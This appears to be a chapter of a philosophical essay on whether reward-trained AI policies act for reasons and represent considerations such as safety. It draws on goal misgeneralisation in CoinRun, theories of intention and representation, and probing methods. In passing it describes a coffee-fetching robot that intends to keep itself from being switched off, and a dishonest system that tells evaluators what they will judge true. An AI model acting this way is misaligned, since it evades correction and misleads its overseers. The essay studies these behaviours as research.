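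Animal training suggests that this argument will be hard to make. A customs officer trains a dog to sit beside luggage that smells of drugs, and rewards it with a toy. The officer does this to stop smuggling, but nobody thinks the dog sits for that reason.

Identical policies are an even greater difficulty for the view that a policy inherits its designers' reasons. Two companies might train robots on the same floor with the same penalties and random numbers, so that the finished weights match exactly. One company wants to protect its workers, and the other wants a lower insurance premium. If each robot inherited its designers' reason, the first would slow down for safety and the second to save money, although they would behave identically in every possible situation. It is much more plausible that they have the same reasons, if they have any. A Teleologist can accept this, because on that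 view the reasons depend on which facts made slowing down increase the reward, and those facts were the same for both robots. The designers' motives affected the training only through the penalties they chose.

### Sripada's argument

A different argument connects the policy's reasons to the reward itself. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that a reinforcement learner can knowingly and competently choose only what its reward function favours. (The reward function is the rule that fixes how much reward each outcome brings.) The argument has five steps:

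1. A designer, or biology in the case of animals, fixes the agent's reward function in advance. This function determines what the agent seeks for its own sake.
2. The agent learns to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring, and comes to choose actions with high predicted reward.
3. An agent acts knowingly if these predictions are accurate, and competently if it makes no mistakes in acting.
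4. If the reward function favours cheese over grapes, an agent that acts knowingly and competently will therefore always choose cheese. It can choose grapes only by accident or out of ignorance.
5. The agent cannot learn to have a different reward function, because that function is the standard by which all its learning counts as success or failure.

In symbols, if Q\*(s, a) is the true total of future reward for taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible, a knowing and competent agent chooses

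$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} Q^{*}(s,a)$$

which means the action with the highest total. Applied to the warehouse, this makes the robot's concern for people quite exact. Slowing down costs 1 point, and passing a person at full speed costs 10, so slowing is worthwhile only if the chance that someone is there exceeds 10%. A robot that knew the chance to be 5% could not knowingly and competently slow down, since that would cost 1 point to save an average of half a point.

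Sripada uses the argument to deny that such agents are morally responsible, and considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. Adding randomness to the agent's choices only makes it less predictable. If a higher-level reward function selects the ordinary one, the higher-level function is fixed in advance too. A designer could instead reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and let it work out what that is, but the agent might equally have started with a reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require, in which case moral reasoning could not influence its motives.

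One objection is that agents with different reward functions might converge on the right aims, just as people who begin with different degrees of belief can come to agree if they see enough evidence and nobody starts out completely certain. Sripada replies that degrees of belief correspond to an agent's learned predictions of reward, which experience does change, rather than to its reward function. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we judge beliefs, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

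### Whether the reward is what the policy seeks

The weak point is step 1, which treats the reward function as both what guides learning and what the agent seeks. Turner's claim that a policy trained by reward need not aim at reward directly challenges this. The coin-collecting agent that learned to run to the right may run skilfully past the coin if someone moves it. In the ordinary sense, the agent is competent at getting to the right-hand side, which its reward function never favoured.

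De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, separates the same two roles in animals and people. He proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the mind tries to maximise this quantity rather than the signals. He compares this with vision, where signals from the retina update your estimate of how far away something is, but the estimate is about the distance, not your retina. You might also want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories, before any new reward signal arrives. On his account, learning from the signals will reach the right values if the signals are not misleading on average. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, learning may not reach those values.

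If de Font-Reaulx is right, an agent can knowingly turn down what its reward signals favour. This doesn't refute all of Sripada's argument, because basic value is itself a target that never changes, and Sripada could make the same argument with basic value in place of reward. De Font-Reaulx's theory is also about natural minds, whereas a policy-gradient method can train a network that contains no estimate of basic value or anything like it.

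Sripada also has a reply to the coin case. By his definition, an agent acts knowingly only if it predicts reward accurately. The agent that runs past the coin does not, so it counts as ignorant and is not a counterexample. This reply saves step 4 but makes the argument much narrower, because it would cover only policies that have fully learned what earns reward and that choose on that basis. Some policies may come close, and the late snapshot of o3 did respond strongly to what it had learned about its grader. Robot A wouldn't qualify, because it depends on the tape.

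Another reply is to replace the designers' reward function with whatever the finished policy values. Sripada allows something similar for people. Someone may come to love the Detroit Lions, an American football team, because an inborn liking for company and displays of athletic skill became attached to that team. Sripada takes the "prespecified reward function" to be shorthand for the inborn basis of such attachments. But if the relevant aims are those the policy acquired in training, step 5 no longer follows, since more training could change them. Sripada could still say that a policy whose weights no longer change cannot knowingly and competently choose against what it values most. That is true of any agent that always does what it values most, whatever made it that way, and nobody can work out what a policy values just by reading the reward function its designers wrote.

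## Responding to a consideration without representing it

A policy's behaviour might show what it values even if the reward function does not. Anyone can test behaviour without first knowing what happens inside the network. If behaving in the right way across enough situations were sufficient for a policy to be guided by people's safety, premise 2 of the representation argument would be false, because the policy could be guided by their safety without representing it.

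### Two strengths of tracking

A policy that tracks a consideration varies its behaviour reliably with it, but "reliably" can mean two things. A policy tracks a consideration in the weak sense, *correlation*, if its behaviour and the consideration go together across the situations it trained in. It tracks the consideration in the strong sense, *sensitivity*, if its behaviour changes when someone changes the consideration and leaves everything else alone. (Some philosophers make a similar responsiveness to reasons a condition of moral responsibility.)

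All three warehouse robots have the same correlation with people, a gap of 90 percentage points between their hit rate (95%) and their false-alarm rate (5%). To measure sensitivity, suppose someone decides at random whether to put a person in each of the 1,000 crossings and leaves the tape where it is. Tape marks 230 of the crossings, so Robot A slows 23% of the time whether or not a person is there. Statisticians write do(x) for bringing x about, as opposed to merely observing it, so for Robot A

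$$P(\text{slow} \mid do(\text{person})) - P(\text{slow} \mid do(\text{no person})) = 0.23 - 0.23 = 0$$

For B and C the same difference is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, assuming that their errors have nothing to do with the tape.

Without the tape, A never slows and loses 2,000 points per 1,000 crossings, while B still loses 330.

B's sensitivity to people does not make it sensitive to danger. Suppose the tape is back and every person stands behind a barrier, where the robot cannot hurt them. B slows for them as usual, but C slows only at its false-alarm rate.

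| Share of people the robot slows for | Tape in place | Tape removed | Tape in place, people behind barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| Robot B | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Robot C | 95% | 95% | 5% |

Only C's behaviour depends on whether harm would follow, but even C responds to collisions in general and would brake for an empty trolley rolling into its path.

The training reward would not favour C here. If the penalty still applied to people behind barriers, C would lose 1,900 points for passing 190 of them at full speed and another 50 for its false alarms, while B would lose 330. C responds best to danger but would score worst, because the designers penalised closeness when what they wanted was safety.

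### A coin at the end of the level

Robot A's failure has a well-known counterpart in real networks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin. They use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for failures in which a policy keeps its skills in a new environment but seems to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

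A success rate can hide the problem unless it is compared with a baseline. According to *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it 55.50% of the time. The paper suggests that the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava, in which case the coin made almost no difference.

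Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what the agent was pursuing instead. Their training method produces a value estimate alongside the policy, which predicts how much reward will follow from each position. Across 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The researchers then built an end wall that the agent could run through. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. One training run had apparently produced two different proxies, with the policy learning to go right and the value estimate learning to favour the wall.

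More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went for coins wherever they were. But a little variety is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in one corner. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The share needed was about the same in a task with keys and chests, but only 1% in a task where the cheese usually sat on a dish.

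Standard training can leave rare failures uncorrected because they barely lower the average reward it maximises. A perfect warehouse robot would lose 200 points over 1,000 crossings, and Robot A loses 330, so A falls short by only 0.13 points per crossing. But whenever a person stands on untaped floor, A loses 10 points where slowing would have lost 1. This shortfall from the best possible result is called *regret*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied methods that repeatedly search for the situations with the largest regret and train on them. They proved that, in the ideal case, such training yields a policy that is close to optimal in every situation the training could have drawn on. Existing methods fall short of this ideal but usually beat standard training. In the keys-and-chests task, one of them did worse because it could not estimate the best achievable score accurately.

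The proof also assumes that the reward is right in unusual situations, which it would not be in the warehouse. Training that selected high-regret situations would present Robot A with people on untaped floor until it stopped relying on tape, and might turn it into something like B. Such training would never turn B into C, and would push C towards B if it included people behind barriers.

Which proxy a policy learns is hard to predict. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more in their mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, some with one goal and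 some with two in succession, and then offered them 276 pairs of objects. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted through the second.

The agents' choices were also surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Nothing in the training required this, since the agents had been given only one goal at a time. The orderly choices don't establish that the agents had preferences, because the scores are the researchers' summary of what the agents did, and a network can make choices that fit such scores without representing them internally.

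Sensitivity can depend on the circumstances. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they were labelled A and refused if they were labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now nearly always answered as Alice. Its answers now depended on what the question asked only under label A. The researchers built the model to behave this way, so the experiment does not show how often such failures arise naturally. It does show that passing a test of sensitivity in one setting guarantees little about another,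 so Robot B might be sensitive to people by day but not at night.

### Intention without a look inside

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in terms of sensitivity. In their opening example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. She would not want to water them if they were going to grow anyway, so she waters them intending to make them grow. More generally, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

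The definition separates what an agent aims at from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were getting the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Means to an end also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and keep anyone from switching it off before it finishes. If any of these were guaranteed, it could skip that step, so it intends all of them, including staying switched on.

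For an agent whose goals are known, the central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

Here π is the agent's policy, π̂ is an alternative, and U is how well things go by the agent's own standards. The right-hand side is the expected value of the alternative if the outcomes Y are fixed as they would have been under π. Suppose a robot cares only about its points and has a person ahead. Slowing scores −1 and keeping its speed scores −10. Slowing ensures that the robot does not pass close to anyone at full speed. If that outcome were guaranteed anyway, because the person stepped away, keeping its speed would score 0, which is better than −1. The robot therefore slowed in order to avoid passing close to someone at full speed. Some actions need several reasons at once. Alice might give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, when no single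 benefit would have been enough. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good. This also excludes side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

Since it is hard to find out what a trained network values or believes, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of intention that doesn't refer to goals or beliefs. It treats the agent as a *policy oracle*, a function that gives the policy the agent would adopt under each possible change to the world. The agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes its policy (again, the set of outcomes must be as small as possible).

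In a test of the behavioural definition of intention, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin. Under the behavioural definition, this change means that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. But the added sentence both guarantees that help will come and means that nobody could blame the model for failing to suggest it. As with Kant's shopkeeper, we would need another case, in which only one of these changed, to tell which one affected the answer.

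Ward and colleagues apply the same test to CoinRun by looking at what agents do when a coin appears directly in front of them. The agent trained with the coin always at the end keeps running, while the agent trained with coins in varied places stops heading for the end and takes the coin. By this test, only the second agent intended to get the coin. This applies the definition slightly loosely, because putting a coin within easy reach does not guarantee that the agent gets it.

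Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran something closer to the ideal test. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid where a locked door blocked the way to the goal. It collected the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, so that the path was open without the key, it collected the key in only 17% of runs. This is good evidence that it had mostly picked up the key in order to get through the door. But the key still influenced the model when it had no use. With no door, 75% of the model's wasted moves went towards the key, and when two equally short paths led to the goal, the model picked up a useless key on one of them 67% of the time. The model therefore responded only partly to the door's absence, which the behavioural definition doesn't capture because it allows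 only a yes or no.

The barrier test in effect applies this definition to safety. When the barrier guarantees that nobody gets hurt, only Robot C changes what it does. By this definition, then, C slows for people's safety and A and B do not, which is probably what most people would say. The definition matches that judgment without mentioning C's forecasts, so it is the best case so far for guidance without a representation.

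### How much the definition lets in

Ward and colleagues concede that the behavioural definition can ascribe intentions to "a very broad range of systems". The thermostat looks like one of them. It stops heating if sunshine warms the room, so it seems to have intended to keep the room warm.

The definition builds on a stricter idea from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022). *Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat would not adapt either if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, and would still switch the device on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

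They say the same of most trained policies. Once the weights stop changing, the policy generally cannot adapt, and only the training process counts as an agent. (Butlin, by contrast, thinks a policy can remain an agent after training ends.) The lender fits this description well. Suppose a regulator had promised before training to even out the two groups' approval rates by arranging extra loans. The gap would always have been zero, the penalty would have disappeared, and training would not have shrunk the postcode reduction from 40 points to 4. The training process was therefore sensitive to fairness, but the same promise made after training would not change how the lender decides.

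This stricter standard may exclude Robot C. Its weights are fixed too, and if its policy is the rule that maps camera images to speeds, a barrier changes the images but not the rule. For language models, Ward and colleagues assume that the policy has changed if the output differs in meaning. Under a similar standard, C would count as adapting, but so would the thermostat. C seems to differ from the thermostat in coping with many more kinds of change, which a single test cannot show.

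A theorem in the same paper gives two conditions that are together sufficient for the behavioural definition to agree exactly with the one based on the agent's own goals and beliefs. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it does what is best by its own standards under every possible change to the world. It must also choose its original policy over an alternative only when it strictly gains by doing so. Fixing an outcome as the original policy would have produced it leaves that policy's payoff unchanged. If a robustly optimal agent then switches to the alternative, the alternative must now be at least as good, which is what intending the outcome requires. Conversely, if the alternative becomes better, the agent switches because it is optimal, and if the two tie, it switches because it no longer gains by staying.

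Without robust optimality, the test can give the wrong result. Suppose the barriers are glass and Robot B's camera cannot detect people through glass. B then speeds past them exactly as C does, so under the behavioural definition it had been slowing for their safety, when in fact it has only lost sight of them. A wire fence would reveal the mistake, since B can see through it and would slow down. Testers can keep adding barriers, but to rule out every such coincidence they would already have to know which changes matter.

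Real policies are far from robustly optimal, although Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 came close enough for the definition to be useful. Some theorems also complicate using their account against premise 2, because they suggest that a robustly optimal agent must have learned a model of its world. If so, the behavioural test is most reliable for the agents most likely to have representations.

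Ward and colleagues also describe a case where they cannot tell whether their definition gives the right answer. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a text containing instructions for making something dangerous, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the item, and named it, the model refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. Two readings fit everything the model did in the experiment but differ about what it represented. On the first, the model did not represent what the text was about until the user named the item, so the teaching was unintentional. On the second, it had represented this all along, and the extra sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, so the teaching may have been intentional.

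A later paper by Ward, Everitt and others, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026), proves more generally that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. Its example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather, including how sunny it was, which its developers cannot check. An honest system reports what it believes, while a dishonest one might give whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true. Both can earn full marks in training, even if the evaluators never make a mistake there. The two systems would give different answers if the evaluators were wrong about something. But to catch the dishonest system that way, a tester would have to know the right answer when the evaluators did not, and nobody knows the right answer about facts that nobody can check.

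### What tracking can show about premise 2

A counterexample to premise 2 would have to be an agent guided by something it does not represent internally. Robot A and the agent that ran past the coin may well not represent people and coins, respectively, but few would say that people guide Robot A or that coins guide the other agent, since correlation is not enough for guidance.

Sensitivity is much better evidence of guidance, but it requires something like an internal stand-in for the consideration. Suppose a robot slows down when a person is added to the scene and nothing else changes. The person's presence can affect the wheels only through the robot's internal states, so at least one of those states must vary with whether someone is there and help produce the slowing. If a state represents whatever it reliably varies with, sensitivity supports premise 2.

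The premise is harder to defend if a state can represent something only when it can be wrong about it. A robot could have no detector and no forecasts, only an enormous table that lists a speed for every possible camera image. With the right entries, it would pass the tape test and the barrier test as well as Robot C does. The command it sends to its wheels might be its only state that varies with danger and with little else. A command to slow down can be a bad one, but it is not clear that it can be false in the way that a forecast of a collision can. Someone who thinks that this robot slows for people's safety, and that the command represents nothing, has to give up premise 2, while someone who thinks that the command represents danger can keep it. Further tests of behaviour would not settle this disagreement, because the table could match Robot C's behaviour in every situation.

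## What makes an internal state a representation

A robot that looks up its speed in a giant table sends its wheels a command that varies with danger and slows the robot down. Whether the command also *represents* danger depends on what it takes to represent something. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes representations as things inside a cognitive system that stand for other things, often outside it. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) notes that psychologists and neuroscientists explain behaviour in these terms with great success, although there is no agreed account of what gives an inner state its *content*, meaning what the state is about.

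### Why correlation is too little

A tree usually adds one ring a year, so its rings correlate with its age. If the tree adds no ring in a year of drought, only somebody who counts the rings, and not the tree itself, can then be mistaken about its age.

A state also correlates with too many things for correlation alone to settle what it is about. In Shea's example, the belief that there is milk in the fridge correlates more strongly with having thought about food than with there being milk. A theory that chose the strongest correlation would therefore misidentify what the belief is about. It would also favour long lists of alternatives, since a bird is always at least as likely to be an eagle or a crow as to be an eagle. If the list included everything that ever sets off the state, the state could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*.

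Dretske's notion of information made the difficulty worse because, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, which leaves no room for error. He therefore held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" carries no information about the tank, but its function is still to indicate the fuel level, so it can be wrong. Learning can also give a state such a function, as it did in the bird that learned to eat red pellets.

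Ruth Millikan starts instead from whatever uses the state, which she calls its *consumer*. A honeybee returning from a patch of flowers performs a dance, and other bees use it to decide where to fly. Two seconds of vertical waggling might mean there is nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. It means this because nectar was there when bees in the past followed such a dance and their colonies benefited. In general, the content is the condition that explains the consumer's past successes. Those successes may have been rare, so a state can have content even if it is usually wrong.

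On both accounts, Robot A's tape-sensing state would be about people, because slowing at yellow tape saved points when a person was there. The state would therefore be mistaken on an empty stretch of taped floor, just as Robot B's detector is mistaken about the coat. This is surprising, because it seemed natural at first to say that A's state correctly registers tape.

Shea doubts that Millikan's account covers most mental states. Brain areas interact in so many directions that it is hard to say which part is the consumer. The function of a general-purpose learning mechanism may also be too vague to determine what a state represents. If you learn to recognise the song of a loon, evolution doesn't determine whether your new state is about loons, one particular loon, or a pattern of sound.

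In Shea's account, a *task function* is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that a process such as evolution or learning has stabilised. A state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition helps explain how the system achieves the outcome. A structural match can play the same explanatory role, as when distances on a map match distances on the ground. Robot B reliably avoids people, and its detector's correlation with people helps explain how. Robot A arguably has no such outcome to explain, since it stops avoiding people once someone removes the tape.

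On all these accounts, a representation can be wrong, and the error can explain a failure. In Shea's example, a man misjudges the time by fifteen minutes, which explains both why he misses his train and why he reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after it left. Similarly, B's false "person" state explains why it treats a coat on a stand exactly as it treats a warehouse worker.

### Detectors and causal relays

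William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that detectors don't represent anything, even when they have a function. A gun's firing pin is designed to move when someone pulls the trigger and to make the gun fire, but nobody thinks it represents the pulling of the trigger. It just passes a cause along. Ramsey thinks that many of the "detectors" in neuroscience are relays of this kind, and that calling them representations adds nothing to the explanation. He is more willing to count inner models as representations when a system uses them in place of the thing modelled. By his standard, Robot C's forecasts would probably represent something, but B's detector would not.

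Shea's approach suggests a reply. The causal chain from trigger to cartridge fully explains what the firing pin does. B's detector, however, fires for people who are facing the camera, walking away, crouching or half hidden behind a shelf. These images may have little in common except that each contains a person, which is also why slowing down is useful in every case. A list of pixel patterns and wheel speeds would leave this out and give no reason to count slowing for the coat as an error.

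Ramsey could answer that this explains why training built the relay, not what the relay does now. Critics raised much the same objection to Dretske, and Frances Egan has objected that Shea's account leaves contents with no explanatory role. The reply to Ramsey still seems good enough for B, because it explains how one state lets the robot cope with people in situations it has never met. It is weaker for the metal strip in a thermostat, because the strip bends with the temperature through a single physical process, and describing that process leaves little for a content to explain.

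### Intelligence without representation

In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that much intelligent behaviour needs no representations. He described robots built in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer avoids obstacles, another makes the robot wander, and a third sends it towards distant places. The robots have no central model of their surroundings. Brooks thought it better to use the world as its own model, sensing it again whenever necessary.

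Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. The part that found cans steered the robot to them but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Brooks accepted that the parts of his robots passed numbers to each other, but denied that the numbers meant anything.

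The robot Herbert did a fairly complicated job without a central model, but it may still have had representations. The stillness of its wheels was the arm's signal to reach, and that signal was useful only when a can was there. If someone had held the wheels still with no can present, the arm would presumably have reached anyway. That would look like an error, at least if a designer's purposes can supply the function that Dretske derived from learning.

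Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, argue that reinforcement learning is best understood in terms of representations. They argue against *enactivists*, who think skilled actions such as catching a leaf in the wind are directed at the world without representing it. Rusanen and colleagues accept that this may be true of a fly, which has little inertia and few options. But a larger animal has to compare many possible actions, including some it has never tried.

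The algorithms they have in mind make this comparison with two components. A *forward model* predicts which situation each action would lead to, and a *value function* estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each situation. The system then chooses the action with the best prospects:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t, a)\, V(s')$$

Here P is the forward model's probability that action a in the present situation leads to situation s′, and V is the value of s′. Most of the situations in this sum will never happen, because the system takes only one of the actions. A situation that never happens can't trigger the state that stands for it, so these states are not relays like the firing pin. Rusanen and colleagues conclude that philosophers have focused too much on states like the "fly detectors" in a frog's eye, which respond to something already present.

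The argument works well for Robot C, which chooses its speed by forecasting. It does not extend to every policy trained by reward, because a policy-gradient method can train a network that has neither component. Rusanen and colleagues also hold that a forward model represents only the algorithm's "synthetic environment", the set of situations its designers defined for it. If so, C's forecasts are not about real people. But the forecasts help C only when they match where real people go, and on Shea's account this is a good reason to say that they are about real people.

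### The chess program and its queen

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but Dennett reported that nothing in the rival program had this content. According to Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, Dennett calls information *explicit* if a physical structure in the right place in the system has that meaning and the system can read it. *Tacit* information is neither stored this way nor implied by anything that is, but it still helps explain what the system does.

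Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a program could come to bring its queen out early. It might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well. If the scoring rewards aggression, few moves score well early in the game, so the program keeps turning to the queen too soon. Or its tactics for controlling the centre might be so poor that good opponents can force the queen out. In that case, Cummins remarks, bringing out the queen is really the opponent's goal.

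A third possibility is that the program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins argues that executing a rule is different from representing it. A rubber band stretches when pulled, but it doesn't represent a rule about stretching. The chess program represents where the pieces stand and that the game has just begun, and it can reason from these facts to choose a move. But it can't reason about the instruction or check it against evidence, so Cummins denies that it believes it should deploy its queen.

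Jerry Fodor defended the view that beliefs and desires are real inner states that have contents and cause behaviour. According to Chandler, Fodor's reply to cases like this one is that talk of beliefs explains behaviour only in the core cases, where an inner state with the right content causes the behaviour. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He compares this to the word "water", which people used to apply to all sorts of liquids. H₂O is what gives water its characteristic effects, and impure samples count as water only in a derivative way. Like Cummins, Fodor treats the early queen moves as a matter of procedure.

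Fodor and Dennett agree that we can't manage without talk of beliefs and desires. But Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, complained that Fodor had not shown that the usefulness of this talk implies the existence of inner states that match it. For Dennett, such talk picks out patterns in behaviour that are real whether or not any inner state corresponds to them.

Chandler tries to make tacit belief more precise. Roughly, a system tacitly believes something if its behaviour relies on that being true to fulfil its function, and nothing in the system checks whether it is true. Robot A would then tacitly believe that people walk where the tape is, and the lender would tacitly believe that its applicants still live where they lived during training. Planets would not believe the laws of planetary motion, because their orbits have no function. Chandler similarly defines a tacit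 desire by the outcome that a behaviour has the function of producing, and concludes that the chess program has a tacit desire to get its queen out early. But in Cummins's first two versions of the example, the early queen moves are an accident that helps the opponent, so they are hardly the function of the program's behaviour.

### Whether a pattern can guide a policy

Tacit beliefs and desires matter to the representation argument because a policy might show a pattern of dispositions that looks like concern for safety without having any internal state that represents safety. If such a pattern could guide the policy, premise 2 would be false.

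Cummins's first version of the chess program suggests that a pattern in behavior can't explain that behavior on its own. If the programmers lowered the score for aggressive moves, the program would bring its queen out later, even though they had changed nothing specific to queens. The preference for aggressive moves guides the program, and the early queen moves result from it. Saying that the program brings out its queen early because it tends to do so only repeats what we wanted to explain. Dennett can still be right that the pattern is real and that opponents should exploit it.

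The version with an explicit instruction is harder, because the instruction guides the program without being represented. But the consideration is the fact that it is early in the game, not the instruction. The programmers took that fact to favour a queen move, and the program represents the fact without representing that it counts in favour of the move.

Robot B is built in the same way. It has a state that stands for a person ahead, but its "concern" for people is just slowing down when it is in that state. Even C, which represents collisions, doesn't represent that collisions are bad. It just follows a rule that selects speeds that avoid them. The chess example therefore raises a doubt about any view on which a system must represent a fact as a reason in order to be guided by it. But it gives no reason to think that a fact can guide a system that doesn't represent the fact at all.

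### Probes, ablation and steering

To find out whether a neural network represents something, researchers need conditions they can test. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three, for a pattern of activity inside a network and a property of the network's input:

1. *Information*: the activity carries information about the property.
2. *Use*: the network uses that information to perform its task.
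3. *Misrepresentation*: the activity could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A *probe* tests for information. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict the property from the network's internal activity alone. If Z is the property and h is the activity, the information that h carries about Z is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

which is the uncertainty about Z (its entropy, H) minus the uncertainty that remains once we know h. A successful probe shows that this quantity is above some minimum. On the warehouse robots' 1,000 training crossings, the uncertainty about whether a person is ahead is 0.72 bits. Knowing whether A's tape-sensing state is on reduces it to 0.23 bits, so the state carries 0.49 bits of information about people. B's detector carries the same amount, because it has the same hit and false-alarm rates.

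A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects, because researchers trained the probe to detect it. For example, A's camera image often contains a person, so the early layers of its network may carry a good deal of information about people that never affects the wheels. A powerful enough probe might even learn to recognise people by itself. Harding therefore prefers simple probes, especially linear ones, which add up activity with different weights, because they are more plausible stand-ins for how the rest of the network uses the information.

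Researchers can test for use by intervening on the network's activity. In *ablation*, they remove the information about a property and see whether the network does worse. Harding adds that it must do worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children", and researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If the model used that information, it should now give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. If it switched to "was", the researchers would have disturbed something else. The same activity can carry information about several properties, so a good ablation leaves the others roughly unchanged. An ablation can also miss a representation if the network reads the information in a way that the intervention didn't affect.

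*Steering* changes a network's activity in a chosen direction instead of removing information. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers push its internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" in the direction that marks a sentence as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it used the original state as a belief about umbrellas. Steering shows what a state can do when researchers set it, perhaps more strongly than would ever happen in normal use. A large push can also disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the property being studied, so it helps to compare its effects with those of random pushes of the same size.

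Harding's test for misrepresentation is a kind of steering. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. We can change the model's internal activity so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the misrepresentation probably caused the error.

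Not everyone thinks the third condition, the capacity for error, is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. The paper also criticises Harding for defining representation relative to a task, although it accepts that this is reasonable for her practical purposes. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the condition redundant, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. Both arguments are against listing error as a separate condition, but a state that could never be wrong would still be a poor candidate for a representation.

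### When a representation is like a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more than Harding does because they want to know when a language model's representation is similar to a belief. They propose four requirements, and a model can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. But in any practical set of test sentences, other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. On one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently learned a proxy for truth, much as Robot A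 learned a proxy for people.

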